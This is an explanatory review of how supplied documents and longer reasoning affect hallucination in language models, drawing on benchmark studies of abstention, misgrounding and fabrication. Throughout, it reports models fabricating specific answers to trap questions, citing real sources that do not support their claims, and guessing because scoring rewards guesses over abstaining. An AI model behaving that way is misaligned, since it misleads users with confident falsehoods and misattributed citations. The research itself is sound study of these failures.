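# Supplied documents and longer reasoning as ways to reduce hallucination in language models

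## Answering from documents, answering from memory, and reasoning longer

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, and it often writes false statements in the same fluent, assured tone as true ones. Researchers call a false statement presented as fact a hallucination. They also use the word for a statement that a document supplied to the model does not support, even if the statement is true. People often confuse the two meanings.

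Developers commonly try to reduce hallucination by giving the model the correct source text along with the question, or by letting it compute for longer before it answers, usually by having it write out its reasoning first. Many products do both. These methods are mostly meant to prevent confident errors, which are wrong answers given without hedging when the model could have answered correctly or declined. Declining, which includes replying that the documents do not contain the answer, is called abstention.

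### Answering from memory

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Each wrong prediction shifts the model's weights slightly. The weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that determine what the model outputs, and once training ends they are all the model retains of the text. When a user asks for the capital of Peru, the model uses the question and its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. It does this without looking anything up. Parametric memory is what a model can state in this way, with no document in the prompt (the text it receives before answering).

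Parametric memory is reliable only for facts that recur in the training text. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title for his dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year.

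The paper's explanation starts from an idealised case in which the training text contains no errors at all. Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid statements with a task that looks easier, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. The statements to sort are half valid ones and half random errors, and the model's own probabilities do the sorting: any statement that the model rates as more probable than a fixed threshold counts as valid. They then prove that

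err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, m is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their real frequency. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, so the second term is tiny. Ordinary next-token pretraining also tends to keep δ small, which leaves roughly twice the sorting error. A model that can't tell a person's real birthday from other dates will therefore write wrong birthdays.

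A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. For such arbitrary facts, the paper's analysis of a simplified setting gives a rule of thumb that the hallucination rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound applies to models fresh from pretraining, before the further training that companies use to reduce errors, so it does not predict the error rate of a finished product. The general pattern still seems to hold after that training. *PhantomBench* (2026) treats it as well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in the training data. When the benchmark asked about concepts that do not exist, models behaved much as they did on rare real ones.

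### Answering from documents

When a model never learned a fact, the obvious fix is to supply the fact. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, automates this. Engineers first split a set of documents into passages and index them. A common kind of index stores a list of numbers for each passage, computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Other indexes use keywords. When a question arrives, the system searches the index for the passages that match it best and inserts them into the prompt with the question, often with an instruction to answer from them. The model then generates an answer.

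The supplied text can be fairly short. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, gave models five retrieved snippets per question on one test set and twenty on another, and capped the total at 6,000 tokens, or several pages. A user who pastes a contract into a chat window and asks about clause 12 is inserting the text by hand, without an index or a search.

Each step can go wrong. Splitting can separate a rule from its exception, and a search can return last year's version of a document. The generating step can go wrong because the model's weights still shape every token, so the answer may draw on the supplied passages, the model's parametric memory, or both. Many systems also attach a citation to each claim, which can lead to misgrounding, where a claim is attributed to a real source that does not support it.

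### Faithful answers and true answers

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied document and factual if it agrees with the world. It can be either one without the other. Suppose an employee of a tile company asks its internal assistant, "How many unused vacation days can I carry into next year?" The company raised the limit from five days to ten in January, but both the old and the new handbook are still in the collection, and the search may return either. If it returns only the old one, an answer of five days would be faithful but not factual.

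| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | New handbook in the prompt, answer "ten" | Old handbook in the prompt, answer "five" |
| Unfaithful | Old handbook in the prompt, answer "ten" | New handbook in the prompt, answer "fifteen" |

The top right cell is a false answer that the model could hardly have avoided with only the old handbook. Whoever left that handbook in the collection is at fault, and improving the model's reading wouldn't help. In the bottom left cell, the model answers ten, perhaps because the company's recruitment page was in its training data, or perhaps because ten is a common number in such policies. The employee gets the right answer, but the cited handbook says five. A grader would mark this answer correct if checking it against the world, but a hallucination if checking it against the document.

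If the model's memory contains "ten" but the document in the prompt has "five", there is a knowledge conflict. Researchers create such conflicts deliberately, for instance by altering a name in a passage, and measure the context-following rate, which is the share of conflicts in which the model gives the document's answer. A company wants a high rate from an assistant that reads its current contracts. But a model that always follows the document will still give the wrong number of days if the document is the old handbook.

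Hallucinations can also be classified by what they contradict. Kalai and colleagues call them intrinsic if they contradict the user's prompt and extrinsic if they contradict the training data or external reality. A false answer about a pasted document can be both.

### When the text is enough

Whether a model should have answered depends on whether the inserted text contains the needed information, and topical relevance is a poor guide to that. Suppose the search returns this sentence from the new handbook: "Employees may carry over unused vacation days up to the limit in Schedule B." The sentence is on the right subject, but without Schedule B the model can't tell what the limit is.

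Joren and colleagues made the distinction precise. A question Q and a context C have sufficient context if and only if there is an answer A′ that is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. They deliberately chose a definition that can be applied without knowing the correct answer, because a running system has no correct answer to check against. A text can therefore be sufficient but wrong, as the old handbook is.

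Their worked examples show how strict the standard is. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient. A sufficient context may require the reader to combine several facts, but not to supply a missing one. For example, knowing that Bob's mother was born in New York is not enough to determine where Bob was born.

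To apply the definition at scale, the researchers used a language model. Given the definition and one example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro sorted sufficient from insufficient contexts with 93% accuracy on 115 deliberately difficult examples that the researchers had labelled by hand. Many studies instead check whether the known correct answer appears in the text, a shortcut that was 81% accurate. Using Gemini's labels, the researchers found that 55.4% of the sampled questions in Musique, a standard test set whose questions need several facts combined, came with insufficient context. That figure is only as reliable as the automatic labels, but it is a large share for a benchmark whose questions are supposed to be answerable.

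When the context is insufficient, a careful model can abstain, or it can answer from parametric memory and state that it is doing so. The risk is that a model will fabricate, meaning it gives a specific answer that is nowhere in the documents. For example, an assistant fabricates if it has only the sentence about Schedule B and replies "eight days".

### Reasoning longer

The other remedy has the model compute more but gives it no new information. Test-time compute is the computation a model does while answering, rather than during training, and it takes three main forms.

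The most familiar method is a longer reasoning trace, the text that a model writes while thinking, before its final answer. This can help with tasks such as counting letters. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten independent trials, and other systems went as high as 7. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably reached the correct answer of 1. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the way models receive text, in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K, and spelling the word out gets around the chunks. The question contained everything needed for the answer, however. Longer reasoning can't produce a fact that the question doesn't contain and the model never learned, such as Kalai's birthday.

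A second form is to sample several answers to the same question and compare them. Repeated runs can differ because the model picks each token partly at random, and the differences are informative. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model without enough knowledge of a subject may give incompatible answers from one sample to the next. The three birthdays are an example.

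The third form is a checking pass, in which a model reviews a draft answer before the user sees it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, combined checking with sampling. They had a model answer each question twice, judge whether the two answers were consistent, and abstain if they weren't. Otherwise, the first answer stood. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Some loss of right answers is expected because inconsistency is only a proxy for falsehood. The check can reject a correct answer if the model's second answer differs, and it won't catch a mistake the model makes twice.

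### What a hallucination rate counts

Any claim that a remedy halves hallucinations depends on which questions the hallucination rate is calculated over. For example, a model that gets 57 of 100 questions right, gets 37 wrong, and declines 6 has an error rate of 37% over all questions, 39% over the 94 it attempted, and 86% over the 43 it didn't answer correctly.

These are real figures, apart from rounding. They describe OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The company's announcement, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), gives an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. Its results page for the test, *AA-Omniscience*, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. The same page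 lists GPT-5.5 at 20 on an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and the 37 wrong answers are 57 minus that 20. The 6 "declined" questions are the remainder, so they include any partly correct answers.

The 86% measures only how often GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer when it did not have the right one. That rate is useful but easily misleads. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 36% on the same test, which makes GPT-5.5 look about 2.4 times as bad. The published index scores imply that Opus 4.7 gave wrong answers to about 20 in 100 of all questions, against 37 for GPT-5.5, which is still a large gap at a little under two to one. Opus 4.7 also got fewer questions right, about 46 in 100.

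Results have since changed a lot. On the current version of the test, from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. This rate isn't directly comparable with April's because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. A low rate also doesn't imply wide knowledge. Argon is not among the top three models by net score (right answers minus wrong ones), which, at a 4% hallucination rate, means it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies about 22 wrong answers in 100 and a hallucination rate near 69%.

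### Why models guess

Further training could in principle teach models to abstain whenever they lack an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero, so a model tuned to score well should never abstain. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. They suggest stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident.

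The proof shows what the scoring rewards, but it doesn't measure how much of a given model's guessing comes from that reward. The incentive remains when a model gets a search tool, as the 2025 paper notes, because a guess still scores better than an abstention whenever the search doesn't return a clear answer. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's plain-language summary of the paper, points out that better search and reasoning won't bring accuracy to 100%, because some questions have no findable answer.

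### Four assumptions behind the two remedies

Intuitively, supplying documents should help a model that lacks a fact, and longer reasoning should help a model that misreads what it is given. Together they can remove confident errors only if four conditions hold.

1. Errors come from missing information, which the right text supplies. This holds for the employee whose assistant had never seen the handbook. It fails if the assistant has the correct page and misapplies an exception for part-time staff.

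2. The model notices when the text lacks the answer. Searches will sometimes return the sentence about Schedule B without the schedule, and the remedy then depends on the model abstaining, which is the behaviour that ordinary scoring discourages.

3. The model follows the text when its memory disagrees. Companies supply documents largely because their facts are newer or more specific than anything in the training data, so these conflicts arise in exactly the cases where the document matters most.

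4. Longer reasoning makes the model check the text. A reasoning trace might quote the relevant line and compare the draft answer with it. But the same weights that produce the answer also produce the trace, and it could just as well spend its extra length building a case for what the model remembered.

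## How many errors the correct text removes, and which remain

If an assistant gives the wrong number of vacation days because it has never seen the new handbook, adding the handbook to the prompt should fix the answer. To measure how often this works, researchers need cases where the prompt definitely contains the right text. Any error in those cases has a cause other than a missing document.

### Wrong answers with sufficient text

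Joren and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the accompanying passages contained enough information to answer them, then counted correct, declined and wrong answers in each group. A language model, which they call a rater, does the sorting. It is instructed to list the smaller questions a reader would have to settle first, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic. It then answers those questions, writes a short explanation and outputs 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. In the worked example in its instructions, the question is when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. According to the text, the publisher was the British Railways Board, which operated from 1963 to 2001, so the label is 1.

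On the 115 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, this rater was wrong about 1 time in 15 when it called a text sufficient. So in some cases where a model seemed to fail to use a good text, the search had failed to find one. The hand-labelled examples avoid this problem. About 63 of them had sufficient text and 52 did not, and five models answered them as follows (in percent).

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Declined | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Declined | Wrong |
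|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Even the best model failed to give an answer that was in the supplied text about one time in seven. Claude mostly declined to answer in those cases and gave only two wrong answers, while Gemma, the smallest of the five whose size is public, was wrong a quarter of the time. The samples are tiny, though, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o differ by only one question when the text is sufficient.

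In the small hand-labelled set, Gemma's wrong answers rose from 25.4% when the text was sufficient to 34.6% when it was insufficient. Claude's rose far more, from 3.2% to 36.5%, so a model that is rarely wrong with sufficient text can still often answer wrongly without it. Joren and colleagues single out Gemma as the model that struggles most to avoid wrong answers when the text is insufficient, but they base this on three larger test sets.

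The larger test sets also show that a weak model can fail to answer correctly even when the prompt contains the answer. On FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, Gemma answered only 27.5% correctly with sufficient text, compared with 89.1% for both Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Gemma reached 64.1% on HotpotQA, a set based on Wikipedia, and the researchers attribute the higher score to its shorter passages.

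These percentages also depend on the grading method. Joren and colleagues used a language model to decide whether an answer was right. When they instead required the exact reference answer to appear in the response, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on Musique with sufficient text dropped from 83.4% to 60.1%. Much of that drop probably comes from correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, since exact matching rejects "August 13, 1896" when the reference is "13 August 1896".

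The gap between the two groups may not come from the text alone, because the groups contain different questions and the ones with insufficient text may be harder. Leaving Gemma aside, models still answered between 33% and 61% of those questions correctly across the three sets, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model got it from the text. Some were yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time. In others the model filled a gap from memory. One such question was which role the lead actress of *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*, and the passages name the sitcom's actresses but not their roles.

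The researchers tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the same questions with and without passages. On Musique, passages raised correct answers from 6.6% to 28.8%, but wrong answers barely fell, from 63.6% to 59.4%. Most of the gain matched a drop in abstentions, from 29.8% to 11.8%. On HotpotQA, wrong answers fell more, from 60.4% to 44.2%. Larger models also abstained less with passages. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all makes a model more confident. That may be so, but developers also want a document system to abstain less, provided the new answers are right.

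### The same questions with and without the correct document

Only some of Mistral's passages were sufficient. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) compared answers from memory with answers given the source documents themselves. They collected 644 official customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025, mostly short orders, many of which amend earlier ones. They used a language model to generate 3,050 questions from these documents. Two customs experts checked every question and answer, and corrected or replaced the roughly 5% that they did not rate fully correct.

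Duty-free rules are like the tile company's handbook in that an old version is still the right answer for its own period. Airline crew could bring in goods worth 100 dollars duty-free in 2012, 300 dollars from 2016, and 150 dollars from June 2025. Without any documents, all nine models in the study failed to put the three limits in chronological order. They arranged them from smallest to largest, apparently assuming that allowances only go up. With the documents, eight of the nine got the order right, so the first assumption held for those eight.

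Each of the nine models, with reasoning switched on, answered every question in three settings: from memory, with up to ten clauses found by a search, and with the full documents the question was based on. The following comparison of the first and third settings pools the results from all nine models.

| From memory | With the correct document | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 28.4% |
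| Right | Wrong | 5.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 37.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 29.2% |

Sobhani and colleagues report the first two rows as a single figure, the 33.9% of items that models know without any document. They give the 5.5% separately as a regression, so the 28.4% is the difference between those two figures. Per 100 questions, models got about 66 wrong from memory. With the correct text, they corrected 37 of those but made 5 or 6 new errors, which left about 35 wrong, roughly half as many as before.

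About one in six of the answers the models got right from memory became wrong when the models were given the document. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly answered from memory that the Advance Rulings Rules 2016 came into force on June 5, 2016. When given the notification, which also carries a date in the Bangla calendar, it answered June 2.

Part of the regression probably comes from lucky guesses that changed rather than from lost knowledge. About a sixth of the questions present a statement that may contain an altered fact and ask whether it is accurate. A model that always answered "inaccurate" would score 51.6% on that task, and the nine models averaged 55.6% from memory. Many of their correct answers must have been guesses, and a guess can easily change when the prompt does. These guesses also mean that the 33.9% overstates what the models knew.

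How much the document helps depends heavily on the task. These are GPT-5.2's scores, in percent.

| Task | From memory | Retrieved clauses | Full documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value set by one order | 41.8 | 87.7 | 86.6 |
| Find the rule in force on a given date | 46.4 | 66.7 | 75.3 |
| Find what changed a given time after a stated date | 11.1 | 32.4 | 59.7 |
| Answer despite a false claim in the prompt | 1.8 | 21.5 | 26.7 |

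When a single clause contains the answer, models do as well with the ten retrieved clauses as with the full documents, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 94.1% with the retrieved clauses. When a model has to work out which of several amendments applied, it needs the full documents and still makes many mistakes. A company that tests only with simple lookup questions will therefore overestimate the accuracy of an assistant that also has to handle amendments and exceptions.

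In the bottom row's task, the prompt contains a confident false statement about the rules, and the model has to answer from the real ones. Sobhani and colleagues conclude from the low scores that models follow a confident false premise rather than the authoritative text. But in their breakdown of the answers, models given the full documents adopted the false claim in 16% of cases and gave the authoritative value in 66%, which suggests a weaker tendency. The scores are low at least partly because an answer must also get the reference dates right, and a wrong date on a one-date question scores zero.

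### What the remaining errors look like

Sobhani and colleagues call the 29.2% a reasoning ceiling because the correct provision was already in the prompt. Two of their published examples make it doubtful that this description holds in general.

In the first case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to name the main legal basis for making customs rules as of May 29, 2024. The right answer is the Customs Act of 2023, but the model named the 1969 Act both from memory and with the document. Only the second answer added that a 2023 audit manual had been written under section 219B of the 1969 Act. The model may well have found the old Act in the supplied text and missed that a newer one had replaced it, even though the repeated error looks like reliance on memory.

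The second example concerns a false statement that the Customs Act 1969 lets officers enter private homes without a warrant. GPT-5.2 responded that this was unsupported, explaining that the document it had was an order amending the licensing rules for customs agents and that any powers of entry would be in the Act. The explanation received no credit because it didn't state the correct rule. If GPT-5.2 described the document accurately, the supposedly correct document didn't contain the answer, and more reasoning would not have produced it. Joren and colleagues found the same problem in Musique, where more than half of the sampled questions had insufficient passages. Nobody seems to have checked whether the documents for the customs questions were sufficient, so the true ceiling could be lower than 29.2%.

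The document also changes the mix of errors. Plain factual errors made up 58% of wrong answers from memory, 53% with retrieved clauses and 50% with the full documents. Two kinds of error that depend on a document, giving a date that conflicts with the source and replacing a supplied value with a remembered one, grew from under 2% of wrong answers to between 4% and 5%. These errors amount to only one or two answers in a hundred, and the total number of wrong answers fell by about half, so Sobhani and colleagues overstate the change when they describe it as trading hallucination for misgrounding.

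The same figures don't fit well with the paper's main claim that models tend to follow a confident memory over the supplied text, since only a twentieth of the failures were classified this way. The classification might miss some cases, because a remembered answer and a misread one can look identical.

When the model was given full documents, errors with the right date but the wrong content fell from 35% to 20% of the judged answers that involve dates, while errors with the right content but the wrong date rose from 2% to 10%. Wrong content is therefore still twice as common as a wrong date, which contradicts the paper's further claim that a wrong date becomes the typical error once the model has the document.

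### Real sources that do not support the claim

The customs study gave models the documents directly. Many products instead let the model search the web and cite what it finds. The model may then cite a source that doesn't exist, or misground a claim by citing a real source that doesn't support it. Misgrounding is harder to catch because the link works and the title looks right.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes one case in which a model claimed that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The model cited the real SimpleQA paper with correct details, but that paper requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper exists would have accepted the claim.

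The benchmark has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The prompt in every turn includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. Outside programming, a judging system picks up to five claims per answer, looks for the cited source, downloads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source is genuine and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rates therefore measure unsupported claims, some of which may be true.

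On average over the four subjects, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. For questions about research papers, Fan and colleagues also report reference errors and content errors separately. With search, Opus 4.5's reference errors fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content errors from 83.9% to 29.5%.

The content figure includes claims whose source was wrong or invented. Since a claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails, subtracting the reference error rate from the overall rate gives the share of claims whose source is genuine but doesn't support them.

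| Research questions | Bad reference | Genuine source, unsupported claim | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

For GPT-5.2, search removed most of the bad references but barely changed misgrounding, so the benefit was mostly that its citations now pointed to real sources. For Opus 4.5, search cut misgrounding in half.

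The models may have made these errors without misreading their sources, because they couldn't open PDF files from their search results, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model could find a paper's title, and perhaps its abstract, and make up experimental details it had never seen. Fan and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited encyclopedic pages more often, while GPT retrieved research papers more often, and they think this likely explains the difference between the two. If they are right, missing text still caused a good part of the misgrounding, and the first assumption is closer to correct than the table suggests.

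The benefit varied by subject. Opus 4.5's error rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2% on medical guidelines, but only from 44.8% to 33.0% on legal questions, where GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. Most of the legal questions come from a set that Magesh and colleagues had used to assess commercial legal research tools. In programming, Opus 4.5's error rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0% with search. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

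The content judgments are less certain than the reference judgments. On about 120 claims, the judging system agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was correct and 87.9% on whether it supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content judgments, so some of the disagreement comes from the task itself. The rates above could easily be off by several points, but that couldn't explain a drop from 84% to 30%. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, so the gap between reference and content errors may have changed.

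Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools also improved factual accuracy on Google's FACTS benchmark. Google's own model ranked first when the article appeared, which is a reason for some suspicion. However, Google keeps part of the test private so that developers can't tune their models to it, and it accepts models from other companies. The article warns that newsroom work has messier inputs than any such test.

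### Reasoning and repeated errors in HalluHard

Fan and colleagues ran several models with and without reasoning, so their results also allow a rough comparison between the two remedies. Without search, turning on reasoning lowered the average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one, at 76.8% against 75.8%. For GPT-5.2, the only GPT model for which the two remedies can be compared, adding search on top of reasoning lowered the rate by another 15.6 points, about three times as much as reasoning had.

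More reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucination further. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. Fan and colleagues point out that models write longer and more detailed answers at higher effort, which creates more chances for error. That explains why an answer would contain more unsupported claims, but it would explain a higher share of unsupported claims only if the additional claims are about more obscure details, which seems plausible.

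In the three-turn design, the prompt contains the model's own earlier answers by the third turn, and the model builds on them. Single questions can't reveal this problem. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns. Hallucination rates rose over the conversation where answers required citations. In programming they fell, probably because users' requests narrowed from "build this" to "fix this function". Even when a developer supplies correct documents, the prompt can end up containing false text if the first answer was wrong and the conversation continues.

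Fan and colleagues also tested whether models abstain when they should, using 350 short questions without documents. Models abstained more often about invented artworks and papers than about real but little-known ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training data contains traces of the real ones, enough to prompt an answer. *PhantomBench* had found that models behaved much the same in the two cases, so the question is open. If Fan and colleagues are right, documents are most needed for little-known real subjects, because models are least likely to abstain on these without one.

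### Sorting the errors that remain

The errors that remain when a model is given documents have at least four causes, and each needs a different fix. The search may fail to retrieve the correct text. If the text is retrieved, the model may misread it, read it correctly but draw the wrong conclusion, or ignore it and answer from memory.

Failed search is the easiest cause of error to isolate. In the customs study, 17.3% of items were right with the full documents but wrong with the retrieved clauses, so retrieval lost more than a quarter of the answers that were right with the full documents. One question asked which tariff code had replaced 3204.13.00 in 2015. The search returned neighbouring orders but not the one that made the change, and Kimi K2.5 replied that it could find no information about a new code. With the full documents, it gave the right code. Joren and colleagues can also isolate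 this cause, using the sufficiency label. HalluHard doesn't isolate it, because its judge compares the claim with the whole source, including parts the model didn't manage to open.

Search can also fail because the question contains an error. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, which describes daily tests in February 2026 with questions based on BBC News reports in six languages, gives the example of a mistaken name. It also points out that a model may retrieve the right page but fail to extract the fact if it had little training in the page's language. As with an ordinary misreading, the system's log would show the correct document.

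Misreading and failed inference are difficult to tell apart, but the customs tasks allow an indirect comparison. With the full documents, GPT-5.2 got 13.4% wrong when one order contained the value and 24.7% when it had to choose between several dated orders. The first figure roughly reflects misreading, and the additional 11 points the difficulty of choosing the version. The comparison is rough because the questions also differ in other ways, such as the length of the expected answer. Joren and colleagues examined individual cases where the rater judged the text sufficient but the grader marked the answer wrong. In some, the model failed to combine facts or made arithmetic errors. In others, the source contradicted the reference answer, so a model could be marked wrong for following the source. They couldn't determine the cause in a substantial number of cases.

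More text can cause misreading. In the customs task with altered statements, models correctly left 69.3% of the accurate statements alone when they had the retrieved clauses, but only 64.2% when they had the full documents. Sobhani and colleagues suggest that a longer text offers more passages that seem to contradict a correct statement. Pasting in full documents instead of searching for the relevant clauses can therefore make a simple check less reliable.

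These studies measure the use of memory less well than any other cause of error. HalluHard does not measure it. Joren and colleagues compared answers with and without passages, but mainly to explain why models were right without sufficient text. The customs study counts answers that replace a supplied value with a remembered one, but reports them together with conflicting dates. Wrong answers that stay the same when the document is added are not reliable evidence of memory use, because an outdated passage can agree with an outdated memory, as DeepSeek's two answers about the 1969 Act show. Separating the effects of the passage and memory requires a document whose answer the model could not have learned in training, and a record of what the model answers without that document.

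## Whether models notice that the documents lack the answer

Some searches return pages that don't contain the answer. Those pages prevent an error only if the model abstains. In Joren and colleagues' hand-labelled examples, models often gave a wrong answer instead. But the questions were about real people and places, so the models may have answered from facts partly learned in training. A cleaner test would need documents about things that could not have been in any model's training data.

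### Documents built from invented facts

Most benchmark designers start with existing documents and pay people to work out the correct answers. RIKER, a four-step method from Roig (2026), *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, starts with the answers and creates documents to match.

1. A program fills a database with invented facts about landlords, tenants, sales agents, rents and dates. It draws names from shared pools and records how people are connected, so the agent who closes a lease also appears in the matching field report and staff evaluation.

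2. Templates turn the database into leases, field reports and staff evaluations. They vary the tone, the order of sections and the optional clauses. No language model writes any of the text, so no model has the advantage of reading its own prose.

3. The program generates questions and an answer key from the same database. Some questions ask for a fact in one document, such as the monthly rent in a lease. Others require counting or adding across many documents.

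4. The program also generates trap questions, which have no answer. Some ask about a person or company whose name comes from the unused part of a pool, so it sounds plausible but appears nowhere in the documents. Others ask about a field that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease without a pet clause.

The right reply to a trap question is "unknown" or "not applicable", and any specific answer counts as a fabrication. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that get a specific answer. Because the program has every fact in advance, scoring requires no human annotators or second model as judge. The prompt contains the whole set of documents, so a failed search can't be the cause of an error.

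The tenants in RIKER's leases are invented, so a model has no remembered facts about them to prefer over the documents. If it gives a pet deposit of 300 dollars for a lease that has none, it may have produced a typical figure or copied the deposit from another lease in the prompt. RIKER's scoring doesn't distinguish between these two causes. In either case, it isn't clear that training a model to trust documents over its memory would prevent the error.

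### How often models fabricate

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran this test on 35 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The runs used 172 billion tokens across three prompt lengths, with eight repetitions of each setting. The table gives percentages for some of the models. "Facts found" is the share of questions answerable from a single document that the model answered correctly. Each fabrication rate comes from the settings at which that model fabricated least.

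| Model | Facts found, 32,000 tokens | Fabricated, 32,000 | Fabricated, 128,000 | Fabricated, 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7 | 1.2 | 3.2 | not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.1 | 3.4 | 12.4 | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 96.6 | 6.6 | 7.2 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.4 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.1 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 96.2 | 19.8 | 22.1 | 33.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7 | 28.1 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
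| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0 | 49.5 | 56.7 | not tested |

At 32,000 tokens, the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.19% of the trap questions, which ask about something absent from the documents. Most of the other leading models did so for 5% to 7% of them, and the median model, typical of open models in late 2025, did so for about 25%.

Fabrication usually increased with context length, but the change varied widely between models. Roig's statement that the rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens refers to GLM 4.5, which rose from 1.19% to 3.19%. Of the 26 models tested at both lengths, 19 fabricated more at the longer one and 7 fabricated less, with a median increase of about 4 percentage points. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6 fabricated answers to 70% of trap questions, and its overall accuracy fell to 38%. Its performance had also collapsed at that length in the earlier RIKER study, so this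 result was probably not due to chance.

Only 11 of the 35 models were tested at 200,000 tokens, and all 11 fabricated more than 10% of the time. Five models had stayed below 10% at 128,000 tokens, but four of those, including GLM 4.5, do not natively support the longer prompt. The fifth, Qwen3 Next, reached 10.25% at 200,000 tokens. The result therefore doesn't show that every model must exceed 10% at that length.

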